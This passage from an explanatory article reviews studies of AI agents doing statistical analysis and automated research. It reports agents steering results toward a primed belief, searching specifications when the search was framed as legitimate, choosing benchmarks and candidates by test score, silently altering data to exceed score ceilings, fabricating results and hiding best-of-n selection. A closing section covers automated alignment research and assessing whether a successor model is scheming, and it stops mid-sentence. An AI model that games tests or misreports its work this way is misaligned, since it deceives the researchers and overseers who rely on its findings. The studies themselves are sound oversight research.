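Nobody can assign a human researcher a political belief at random, but anyone can assign one to an AI agent. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, did so for four questions on which human researchers disagree:

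- Does immigration change how much people support the welfare state?
- Is coffee good or bad for health?
- Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?
- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influence body mass index?

The researchers wrote two opposing personas for each question. Each persona was a short paragraph that stated a belief and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. None told the agent to p-hack or reach a particular result. The agents were copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6.

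Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds. It recorded the results and its reasons, and used everything it had seen to plan the next round. After the tenth round it chose one of its hundred models as its finding. There were 20 agents for each of the eight personas, which gave 160 reports. A second AI agent then checked each report and corrected its statistical inference where necessary, and a third judged whether the report had a major methodological error. Miao and colleagues based their results on the 137 reports that passed.

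On immigration, agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report positive effects, and those with an anti-immigration persona tended to report negative ones. The average gap was 0.020, or two percentage points of support for welfare for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 human teams with a stated position, the gap was 0.028, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large. The opposing personas also reported different results on the other three questions, and the immigration gap appeared again when the researchers used OpenAI's Codex agent.

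The 72% figure is less reliable than the gap among the agents because it depends on the disputed human data. The labels for the human teams are also rough. Miao and colleagues say they counted a team as anti-immigration if it believed the hypothesis and as pro-immigration if it doubted it, but someone can favour immigration and still expect it to weaken support for the welfare state.

The agents differed from people much more in statistical significance. The average gap in z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 0.6 between the two groups of human teams and 5.7 between the two groups of agents.

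Miao and colleagues also gave the agents a version of the immigration data with the link removed. They shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year and left everything else unchanged. The personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. Both groups had the same data in each test, so their choices must explain the gap in the real data too. The shuffled data show that such choices can produce opposing findings even when there is no link to find, because a single shuffle of 107 items leaves many chance patterns and an agent that fits a hundred models will find some of them.

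### What the reviewers could and could not detect

The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and its pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas on any question. This comparison would miss a weakness that both personas shared. Among the human teams, those with strong views on either side received the low scores.

Miao and colleagues then asked three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics to judge each of 40 reports. The reviewers did not know that AI agents had produced the analyses. They read a summary of the method, about as detailed as the description in a typical article, and judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. For 31 of the 40 reports (78%), at least two of the three reviewers found no such error.

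The reviewers agreed little with one another, averaging 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement. Individual reviewers passed 69% of the reports on average, so a score of 0.30 means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time, compared with 57% if each had passed 69% of the reports at random. Three people passing reports at random at that rate would also produce a majority in favour of about 31 of the 40 reports, which is the number that passed.

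This means that the panel could not reliably tell the better analyses from the worse ones, so its 78% is weak evidence that any particular report was sound. The analyses were not necessarily bad, because the verdicts would look much the same if all 40 were about equally defensible and each reviewer had a few personal objections. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, which is also not far above chance when most reports pass.

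Reviewers were instructed not to treat a different reasonable choice as a mistake. A reviewer who follows that rule will pass two reports with opposite conclusions if the choices in each are reasonable, and has no way to learn that each agent had 99 other models to choose from.

### Separating exploration from selection

An agent can reach a preferred answer by trying analyses that tend to produce it, or by trying a fair range of analyses and reporting the one that supports it. Miao and colleagues call the first *exploration* and the second *selection*. Human many-analyst studies usually can't distinguish the two because researchers rarely record the models they discard.

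The team averaged the ten models of each round across all agents with the same persona, and took the gap between the two personas. If *G*₁ is the gap in the first round, *G*₁₀ the gap in the tenth and *G*_F the gap between the models that the agents finally chose, then

exploration = *G*₁₀ − *G*₁ and selection = *G*_F − *G*₁₀.

In the first round, the gap was close to zero on all four questions. It grew over the following rounds and again when the agents chose their final models. Both increases contributed substantially to the final gap on every question.

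How much exploration and selection each contribute depends on the baseline used for selection. If the gap rises steadily from 0.001 in the first round to 0.012 in the tenth, and is 0.020 between the final choices, the formulas give 0.011 for exploration and 0.008 for selection. But the agents could choose from all hundred models, and a random choice among those would give a gap of only 0.0065 on average. Measured from that baseline, selection adds 0.0135. Miao and colleagues' method therefore probably understates the contribution of selection, unless there was a good reason to prefer the later models anyway.

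Two agents got almost the same result from a simple model, a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare, but their notes show that they treated it differently. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and decided to adjust for them in the next round. Each response is reasonable, and a good statistician might well have made the same adjustment. The bias comes from raising the objection only when the result is unwelcome, just as the researcher in the first section rechecked only her failed runs.

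A judge with one agent's complete record could detect selection by comparing the final model with the other 99. Exploration is harder to detect because the record doesn't include analyses the agent never tried. The judge needs records from other analysts to find those.

### Mapping the possible analyses

In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers list the reasonable options for each choice and run every combination. Six outcomes, two measures of immigration, three sets of countries and four sets of controls would give 144 specifications. A *specification curve* plots the resulting estimates from lowest to highest, and a grid underneath shows which choices produced each one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, the psychologists who ran the Beatles experiment, published the specification curve method in 2020.

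A person usually has to write the list of options, which takes a lot of work and limits the result to what that person thinks of. Miao and colleagues had AI agents supply the specifications instead. They pooled about 6,000 immigration models from the two opposing personas and a neutral one with no stated belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed review.

The median estimate was slightly negative (−0.0017), and 71% of estimates were below zero. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. With other choices held equal, the odds of a positive result were about five times higher for models that used flows and about nine times lower for models that used stocks. Pro-immigration agents used flows more often and stocks less often than anti-immigration agents did. More generally, pro-immigration agents favoured options that tended to give positive results.

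A computer model could predict the sign of an estimate from the choices behind it. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it would correctly identify which was which 92% of the time. This figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because specifications from the same agent could appear in both the training and test data, and an agent's successive specifications are often nearly identical.

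The options on such a map also have to be real alternatives. Immigrant stocks and flows may not be, because a country can have many settled immigrants but few new arrivals, and the two could affect public opinion differently. Analysts who use different measures may then disagree only because they are answering different questions. Balaji and colleagues cite Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument that most multiverse analyses don't justify the alternatives they include, and that uncurated analyses can become analytic "black holes".

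Miao and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating the immigration experiment with the same question for every agent, which was to estimate the effect of the stock of immigrants on an average of the answers to the survey questions. A gap between the personas remained, so differing interpretations of the question cannot explain all of the original gap.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, short for multiverse value, to turn the map into a test of a single claim. The m-value compares a result with those that other analyses would give on the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with those that the same analysis would give on other data.

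Let *D* be the data, and *A* a complete set of analysis choices drawn from a distribution Π of acceptable ones. *T*(*D*, *A*) is the resulting statistic, such as an estimate or a z-statistic, and *t*₀ is the one that somebody reported. The m-value is

m(*t*₀; Π) = 2 × min{ P[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≤ *t*₀], P[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≥ *t*₀] }.

It is twice the share of analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. The share is doubled because a result can be extreme in either direction.

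Suppose a team reports a z-statistic of 2.4, which gives a p-value of 0.016. A reviewer collects 200 acceptable analyses of the same data. If three of them give 2.4 or more, the m-value is 2 × 3/200 = 0.03, and the reported result is unusual. If 60 do, the m-value is 0.60 and the result is typical, though the p-value is still 0.016.

If a reported analysis is a random draw from Π, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of reports should have an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues used their 4,392 specifications as Π and calculated m-values for 897 models from the 42 human teams. Of these m-values, 13.5% (about 121, compared with an expected 45) were below 0.05, and 1.8% were below 0.01. Among statistically significant models, 40% of the human teams' models and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

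The middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned 0.040, while the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis was only 0.014 wide. A reader of one paper would see only the narrower range. The full set of agent analyses cost about $100, far less than organising dozens of human teams.

### Weaknesses of the m-value

Miao and colleagues consider the human results consistent with substantial selective reporting, but other explanations are possible. The human teams submitted about 21 models each, including checks on their main results, so many of the 897 models were not findings that anyone had singled out. About a fifth of the 897 belonged to families of models that the agents never used. The agents' models, unlike the human ones, had also been through an AI review that repaired faulty standard errors. A team that made its standard errors too small would get a very large z-statistic and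 a small m-value without having searched for them. One anti-immigration team reported a z-statistic of −12.2.

The m-value also depends on the choice of Π, which here was an equal mix of runs from three personas, each told to vary seven kinds of choice. More neutral agents, or a different list of choices, would have produced a different distribution. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this, and tested part of it by rebuilding the map with Codex. The two maps ranked the human models similarly by m-value (rank correlation 0.93), and 93% of the models fell on the same side of 0.05 in both. The other 7% is about 63 models, half the number flagged in the original map, so the choice of agent could change the verdict on a single paper.

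An unusual analysis may also be the best one. If 95 analysts out of 100 overlook a source of bias and five correct for it, the five may well get small m-values. In the heart-drug research of the 1980s, for example, Lown's group was right to count deaths, but its method would have been an outlier among those then in use. Bertran and colleagues also warn that agents built on similar language models may overlook the same problems, and an error that most of them make would look typical. A small m-value is therefore a reason to ask why a team chose its analysis.

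The opposite failure, in which the m-value misses a p-hacked result, may matter more. The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and a claim gets an m-value below 0.05 only if it lies outside that range. Someone who searched for a negative effect and reported a z-statistic of −4 would have a p-value of about 0.00006 and would not be flagged, even though 29% of the acceptable analyses pointed the other way. Greater disagreement among the analyses widens the range and gives a p-hacker more room to choose within it. A reader would learn more from the whole specification curve than from the m-value alone.

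### Studies that found steadier agents

Alizadeh and colleagues tested the same hypothesis on the same survey and got a different result. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, giving each agent 20 runs under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one added a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and one included an instruction to favour results that supported the hypothesis.

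The stated belief made almost no difference to the estimates. For both agents, the average effect was −0.008 standard deviations under the neutral prompt and −0.007 with the belief added. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases small enough to be due to chance. The agents changed their methods, but not in the direction that anti-immigration researchers had. Claude Code, for instance, included more countries and simplified its models.

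The instruction to favour supportive results had a much larger effect on one of the agents, Claude Code, which concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex reached that conclusion in only five runs, up from three. Yet the share of Claude Code's models with a significant negative effect rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore distinguish the *design layer*, where an agent chooses its methods, from the *verdict layer*, where it turns the estimates into a conclusion, and locate the bias in the verdict layer.

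They attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as four significant negative results out of six. Under the confirmatory prompt only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because a rule written in advance gave little protection when the prompt had already indicated which answer the user wanted. By the same counts, at least six of the eight confirmatory runs with a rule also ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt.

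*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), a working paper by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, also found the agents fairly steady, according to a summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026). Two coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, under different levels of pressure to find one. Their estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and they refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described the same kind of search as a legitimate statistical exercise, they searched systematically through specifications and inflated the estimates, more so where the study's design left more choices open.

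Balani and Panda also tested interpretation on its own by giving a language model finished results to describe. When they asked for harsh criticism of a genuine effect, 97% of the responses wrongly cast doubt on it, compared with none under a neutral request. When the results contained a confounder that explained the apparent effect, none of 120 responses got the conclusion wrong under any prompt. The numbers were fixed throughout, so checking only the calculations would have revealed no errors in any response.

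### Why the studies disagree

Bertran and colleagues help reconcile these results because they tested both stated beliefs and active searching in one experiment. They ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three other datasets: the football referee dataset, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running American election survey. They told the analysts exactly which quantity to estimate. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others encouraged the analyst to look for support.

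Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the prompt that most strongly encouraged a search than under the most sceptical prompt.

| Study | What the researchers compared | How the agents worked | Effect of a belief alone | Effect of a request to find support |
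|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | The one model each agent chose | Ten rounds, with a reminder of the belief in each | Large | Not tested |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | The average of all models in a run, and the verdict | One run, with a plan | None detected | Large on verdicts, for one agent of two |
| Bertran and colleagues | The final estimate and the verdict | One run, with the target quantity fixed | Modest | Large |

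Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every model in a run, so their estimates could reveal biased exploration but hardly any biased selection. If two agents fit the same 50 models, and one reports the most negative estimate while the other reports the middle one, their averages are identical. Miao and colleagues compared only the chosen models, which show the full effect of selection. They also compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which should give a smaller difference.

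This can't explain everything, because Alizadeh and colleagues also looked at verdicts, and a stated belief barely changed those either. Differences in the prompts probably explain some of the rest. Miao and colleagues gave the agent a belief, but also told it to approach the analysis from that perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible, and they reminded it of its perspective at the start of every round. This is closer to a request for a partisan analysis than the single sentence Alizadeh and colleagues used, although Miao and colleagues describe it as priming with a belief alone.

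The rounds may matter just as much. In the first round, before the agents had seen any results, the opposing personas produced nearly identical estimates, consistent with the other studies. The estimates diverged only as the agents saw results, were reminded of their beliefs and tried again. It is not clear whether the repeated reminders or the repeated searching caused this. Running the ten rounds without the reminders would help separate the two. The studies also used different models, and Alizadeh and colleagues' two agents responded so differently to the same instruction that a result for one model may not hold for another.

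The reviewers also had access to different material. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs whose prompt was neutral or stated a belief, and more than half of those whose prompt told the agent to look for support. These rejections reduced the effect of the prompts but did not remove it. The auditor also checked for other faults, such as invented results, so not all of the rejections were for searching among models. Miao and colleagues' reviewers saw only a summary of the final model, so they could not have rejected any report for such searching.

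## AI systems that run machine-learning studies and choose what to report

People gave the AI agents that analysed the immigration data a question and a dataset. Some AI systems also propose a method, pick the datasets to test it on, run the experiments and write the paper, so a single system makes nearly all the choices described so far. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make these choices. Both are open-source programs built on language models. The AI Scientist v2 had already generated a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

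### Training, validation and test data

A researcher who develops a machine-learning method usually splits the data into three parts. The method learns from the *training* data, and the researcher compares versions and settings of it on the *validation* data. The researcher sets the *test* data aside and scores the finished method on them once, at the end. That score is a fair estimate of how the method will do on new data only if nobody has used the test data to make a choice. A researcher who tries twenty versions on the test data and keeps the best has used the test data for validation, and has no unused data left for a fair estimate.

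Luo and colleagues invented a task for their experiments. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol is a triangle, square, circle or diamond in one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether a row's correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The AI system has to design a method that learns the rule from labelled rows.

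Results on an existing dataset would have been hard to interpret. Language models train on much of the internet, so a system might do well on a famous dataset because its model had memorised the answers. The system might also choose a dataset because it is popular, which could be mistaken for choosing it because it is easy. With their own task, the researchers could set the difficulty and corrupt a known share of the labels, so they knew what results an honest study could produce.

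### Which benchmarks the systems chose

A *benchmark* is a standard dataset on which researchers compare methods. Luo and colleagues built 20 for the symbol task, each harder than the last because it had longer rows, more kinds of symbol or a more complex rule. They gave each a random five-letter name and shuffled the list for every run. They showed the systems each benchmark's name and supposed best published accuracy, which was higher for easier benchmarks, and told them to choose four.

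The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research plans with the published scores in view and 1,000 without them.

| Difficulty of chosen benchmarks | With published scores | Without published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Only about a third of the plans named their benchmarks, so the percentages cover only those plans. The choices were spread almost evenly without the scores, at about 20% per tier, but nearly half were in the easiest tier when the scores were included.

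Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it chose any, and in 79.6% when the researchers removed the published scores. A random choice would produce those four about once in 4,845 runs. The system did not favour easy or hard benchmarks.

The AI Scientist v2's choices are biased in one direction, so a hundred of its papers would together make methods look more accurate than they are on a typical benchmark. Agent Laboratory used the first four benchmarks on a shuffled list, which made them a random sample, so a hundred of its papers would be about right on average. If the list isn't shuffled, whoever writes it chooses the benchmarks, perhaps without realising it, and someone who lists the easiest ones first will get a paper about easy benchmarks. Shuffling the list would prevent that, but it would not correct the bias in The AI Scientist v2.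 That requires hiding the published scores until the system has chosen its benchmarks.

However, the result for The AI Scientist v2 is less damning than it looks. The system was told to justify its choice partly by how well the benchmarks suited the algorithm's strengths, which is close to requesting a favourable choice. It was also told to improve on the published scores, which is harder when those scores are high. If the best published accuracy is 95%, a new method can gain at most five percentage points. Choosing benchmarks with high published scores therefore makes a paper's accuracy look impressive but makes it harder to claim progress. The system also chose before running any experiments, so it could not have been picking benchmarks on which its own method had done well.

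A reader who sees only the four benchmarks in the paper can't detect either fault. The run log is more useful because it contains the whole list in the order the system received it.

### Which measures the systems reported

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems would report whichever measure made them look better. They defined two measures that were equally suitable for the task. *Shape-weighted accuracy* gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape:

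SWA = Σ C(Sᵢ) × [correct on Sᵢ] / Σ C(Sᵢ)

Here C(Sᵢ) is the number of different shapes in row Sᵢ, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Colour-weighted accuracy* counts colours instead. The researchers then flipped some test labels to make one measure lower than the other. With the shape labels corrupted, for instance, a simple baseline scored 68.0% on the shape-weighted measure and 71.5% on the colour-weighted one.

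The runs showed no evidence of deliberate misuse. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the other measure gave a better result. According to its logs, it made this choice while planning, before it had any results. When the colour-weighted measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the measure with the better result, but three runs are too few to rule out chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In 16, it reported neither and instead used something else, such as its training loss.

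With only ten runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed an occasional bias, but it rules out a strong tendency to pick the better number.

### Undisclosed changes to the data

Another experiment checked whether the systems trained on the test data. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that had learned the true rule perfectly could score only 80% or 70%. A higher score would be suspicious. Each system did 20 runs.

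Neither system trained on the test data, but some scores were too high because the system had not used the data as given. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71% against a ceiling of 70% because it had used only part of the benchmark. In another, it made up its own dataset and wrote in the log that this would allow faster training. Neither run's paper disclosed the change.

The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of its 20 runs, and in three of those it reported 100%. In these runs it often used a smaller sample or generated new data, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

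Rerunning the code might well give 100% again, but on a test the paper does not describe. Luo and colleagues noticed the problem because they had set the highest legitimate score themselves. In an ordinary project nobody knows that limit, so a very good result may look like a success.

### Choosing a study by its test score

During a project, both systems generate several candidate studies, each with its own plan, code and results. A scoring step then picks the most promising candidate, which the system develops further or reports. This step has access to the test scores, so Luo and colleagues tested each system to find out whether the step used them.

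1. They had the system carry out 20 projects on the symbol task and kept a log of every attempt.
2. From each project they took five candidates with a clear ranking. Candidate 1 had the best training, validation and test scores, and candidate 5 had the worst.
3. They ran the scoring step on the five candidates ten times per project, which gave 200 picks.
4. They inverted the test scores, so that candidate 1 now had the worst and candidate 5 the best. The training and validation scores stayed the same.
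5. They ran the scoring step another 200 times.

If the scoring step relied only on training and validation scores, as it should, the picks would have stayed about the same.

| Candidate, ranked by training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
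| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 mostly followed the test scores. After they were inverted, it picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49.0% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory still picked one of the two best candidates 64% of the time, but it picked the worst 10.0% of the time, up from 1.0%.

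The 200 picks came from only 20 projects, so they are not fully independent, and the paper's extremely small p-values overstate how certain the result is. But the shift in The AI Scientist v2 is too large for this to matter much.

The inverted candidates were also unusual. If a method does very well in validation and badly in testing, a careful researcher will suspect that something went wrong and may prefer a different method. She would then need new test data, because she has used the old data to choose. In most real projects the validation and test scores roughly agree, so a system that chooses by test score will often pick the same study it would have picked without it.

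### How much the choice can inflate a score

The formula for the best of several chatbot variants also applies here. If a method's true accuracy is 70%, its score on *n* test items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*), or about 0.46 percentage points for 10,000 items and 4.6 for 100. On average, the highest-scoring of five equally accurate methods scores 1.16 standard errors above its true accuracy, or about half a percentage point on 10,000 items and five points on 100.

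| Candidates scored on the test data | 100 test items | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 10 points | 3.3 points | 1.0 point |
| 500 | 14 points | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |

These are upper limits on the contribution of luck, because candidates tested on the same items share some of their errors.

Luo and colleagues used 10,000 test items in this experiment, so choosing among five candidates could have inflated the score by only about half a point. Real projects may involve many more candidates, because the systems keep generating new ones from those they pick. The undisclosed sampling described above makes the problem worse, because testing on only 100 of the 10,000 items makes the possible inflation ten times larger.

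Rerunning the chosen study on the same test items would give the same inflated score. Fresh test items would remove the inflation, but a half-point drop is hard to detect in a single paper because the score on 10,000 fresh items has a standard error of about half a point. Retesting a few dozen papers on fresh items could reveal the inflation as an average drop in score.

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a report in which an AI agent claims to have raised a score from 99.31 to 99.42 after twelve rounds of optimisation. The paper's auditing program, ReAgent, reran the evaluation and also got 99.42. This confirms the final score, but does not show whether the gain is larger than luck would produce if the agent kept the best of twelve versions.

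### Auditing papers with and without their logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults when given instructions on how to recognise each one. For each of the four (poor benchmark choice, training on test data, misuse of measures, and selection by test score), they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

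| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Correct verdicts, selection by test score only | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper, and much better when it had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require both.

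Part of this contrast comes from how the team built the test. Training on test data and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team added them by hand. To add training on test data, they changed the code and then the logs to match. If the paper contained no trace of the change, no auditor could have found the fault from the paper. The comparison for selection by test score is more informative, assuming those examples came from the systems themselves. The auditor found 32% of those cases from the paper and 67% with the logs and code.

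False alarms also limit how much a flag from the auditor can show. With logs and code, it flags 78.3% of faulty projects and 30.0% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. If half of all projects are faulty, as in the test, 72% of flagged projects are faulty. If only one in ten is faulty, that share falls to about 22%. A flag is therefore a reason for someone to read the log, but it is far from proof of a fault.

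Shen and colleagues adapted Luo and colleagues' auditor to run on a newer language model, GPT-5.4, and tested it on 96 code repositories produced by an automated research system. It caught all 28 repositories in which the report did not match the code, but it was right about only 31.25% of the repositories overall, which implies that it flagged 94 of the 96. The test was somewhat unfair to the auditor, because Luo and colleagues designed it to find faults in method, and some of the repositories it flagged may have had real faults that Shen and colleagues were not counting.

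ReAgent was right about 78% of the repositories on the same task. That is a modest improvement on the 71% an auditor would get right by passing every repository, though such an auditor would catch no problems. Shen and colleagues also state that ReAgent does not judge whether an experiment was well designed.

### What audits of newer systems have found

Luo and colleagues tested two open systems that ran on language models available in 2025, so their percentages may not apply to 2026 systems. Newer audits cover more capable models, but most check for fabricated or misreported results rather than selection, and a system could stop inventing numbers and still be just as selective.

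*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) found that AI research systems fabricated or misrepresented results in 34.2% of 231 runs designed to pressure them to complete a task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined more ordinary projects in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. Their framework, ResearchArena, gave three programming agents (Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Kimi Code with K2.5) brief guidelines and let them carry out whole studies in 13 areas of computer science. The agents wrote 117 papers in total.

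An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly more than the 5.42 estimated for a typical human submission to ICLR in 2025. The same reviewer gave accepted human papers 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, so its scores barely separated good papers from bad. AI reviewers that could also open the code and logs gave lower scores to all three agents' papers. After inspecting the papers and files themselves, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference or journal.

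| Share of papers with each fault | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that do not match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Too few experiments to support the claim | 41% | 26% | 82% |

Checking can find mismatched results and fake references one at a time. Missing experiments are closer to selection, because someone reading only the paper may not learn what the agent had planned. Zhang and colleagues do not show that agents dropped experiments because the results were disappointing. They think Kimi Code, which planned about 13 experiments per study, simply planned more than it could carry out. Codex had the fewest mismatches, but many of its papers were small pilot studies, so matching numbers did not mean there was much evidence.

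All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones, a problem readers can spot without any logs.

Later models do better on integrity checks but are still far from perfect. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and might have favoured its own work. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had but ranked the agents' developers in the same order.

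They also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real, but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper claimed. Searching the files for a number would miss most of these errors because the number is there, so a checker has to establish which run produced it. Even a number from the right run may be the best of fifty runs, so the checker would also need to look at the other 49.

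Evidence on newer systems is more limited but suggests that selection continues. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared when the out-of-scope selection was removed.

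Shen and colleagues checked 96 repositories by hand and found that test data or answers had influenced the work in seven. Their definition includes both training on test data and using it to choose settings or random seeds, and they do not give separate counts. Eight repositories reproduced their reported numbers even though the code did not do what the report claimed, so a checker who only reran the experiments would have passed them.

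Detecting selective reporting usually requires a system's logs, which developers often don't release. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 research systems and found that 20 (83%) released their code, but only nine (38%) released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Sixteen (67%) disclosed how they selected results, though this figure is rough because a second coder, working only from abstracts, agreed with the original selection label for just six of ten systems.

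## Automated alignment research and the overall safety assessment

AI developers also plan to have AI agents study whether future AI systems are safe. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The main reason to automate it is speed. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a scenario in which AI agents rapidly improve AI capabilities while safety work still depends on slow human labour. Developers would then have to hold capabilities back a great deal or accept the danger.

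### The plan and its product

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe a plan in which copies of one agent, Agent N, work with human researchers on the safety of its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2. The hope is that each successor is only slightly more capable, so that the existing agent can handle the research.

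In the early stages, agents run experiments while people choose the research directions and write the assessment. Later, agents do more of the choosing and writing, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

The assessment has to be a judgement because researchers can't safely put a possibly dangerous system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to decide how relevant each result is to the real system and combine them.

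Scientists often make such judgements badly and correct them later. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity ruled it out. In a safety assessment, the correction may come too late, because developers could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

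### Wrong results and wrong combinations

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways automated alignment research could mislead people without sabotage. In an *output-level failure*, an individual result is wrong. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model would learn from the name that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Developers also train agents partly on human approval, which tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

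In an *aggregation-level failure*, each result is correct within its stated uncertainty, but someone combines the results as if their uncertainties were unrelated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 is safe and all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

Such connections can arise because agents share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), human reviewers share biases, or researchers use the same methods. Some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are hard to find. The papers in a group may depend on one another even when no two of them appear related.

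### Ten tests that share an assumption

Suppose a safe system always passes a certain kind of test and a dangerous one passes half the time. Each pass then favours "safe" by two to one. If a new system passes ten of these tests and the tests are independent, the likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who initially saw a 20% risk that the system was dangerous (odds of four to one in favour of safety) should now put the odds at about 4,096 to one, which is a risk of about 0.02%.

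Now suppose that all ten tests assume the system can't tell a test from real use. There is a 20% chance that this is false, in which case a dangerous system passes every test. The probability that a dangerous system passes all ten is then

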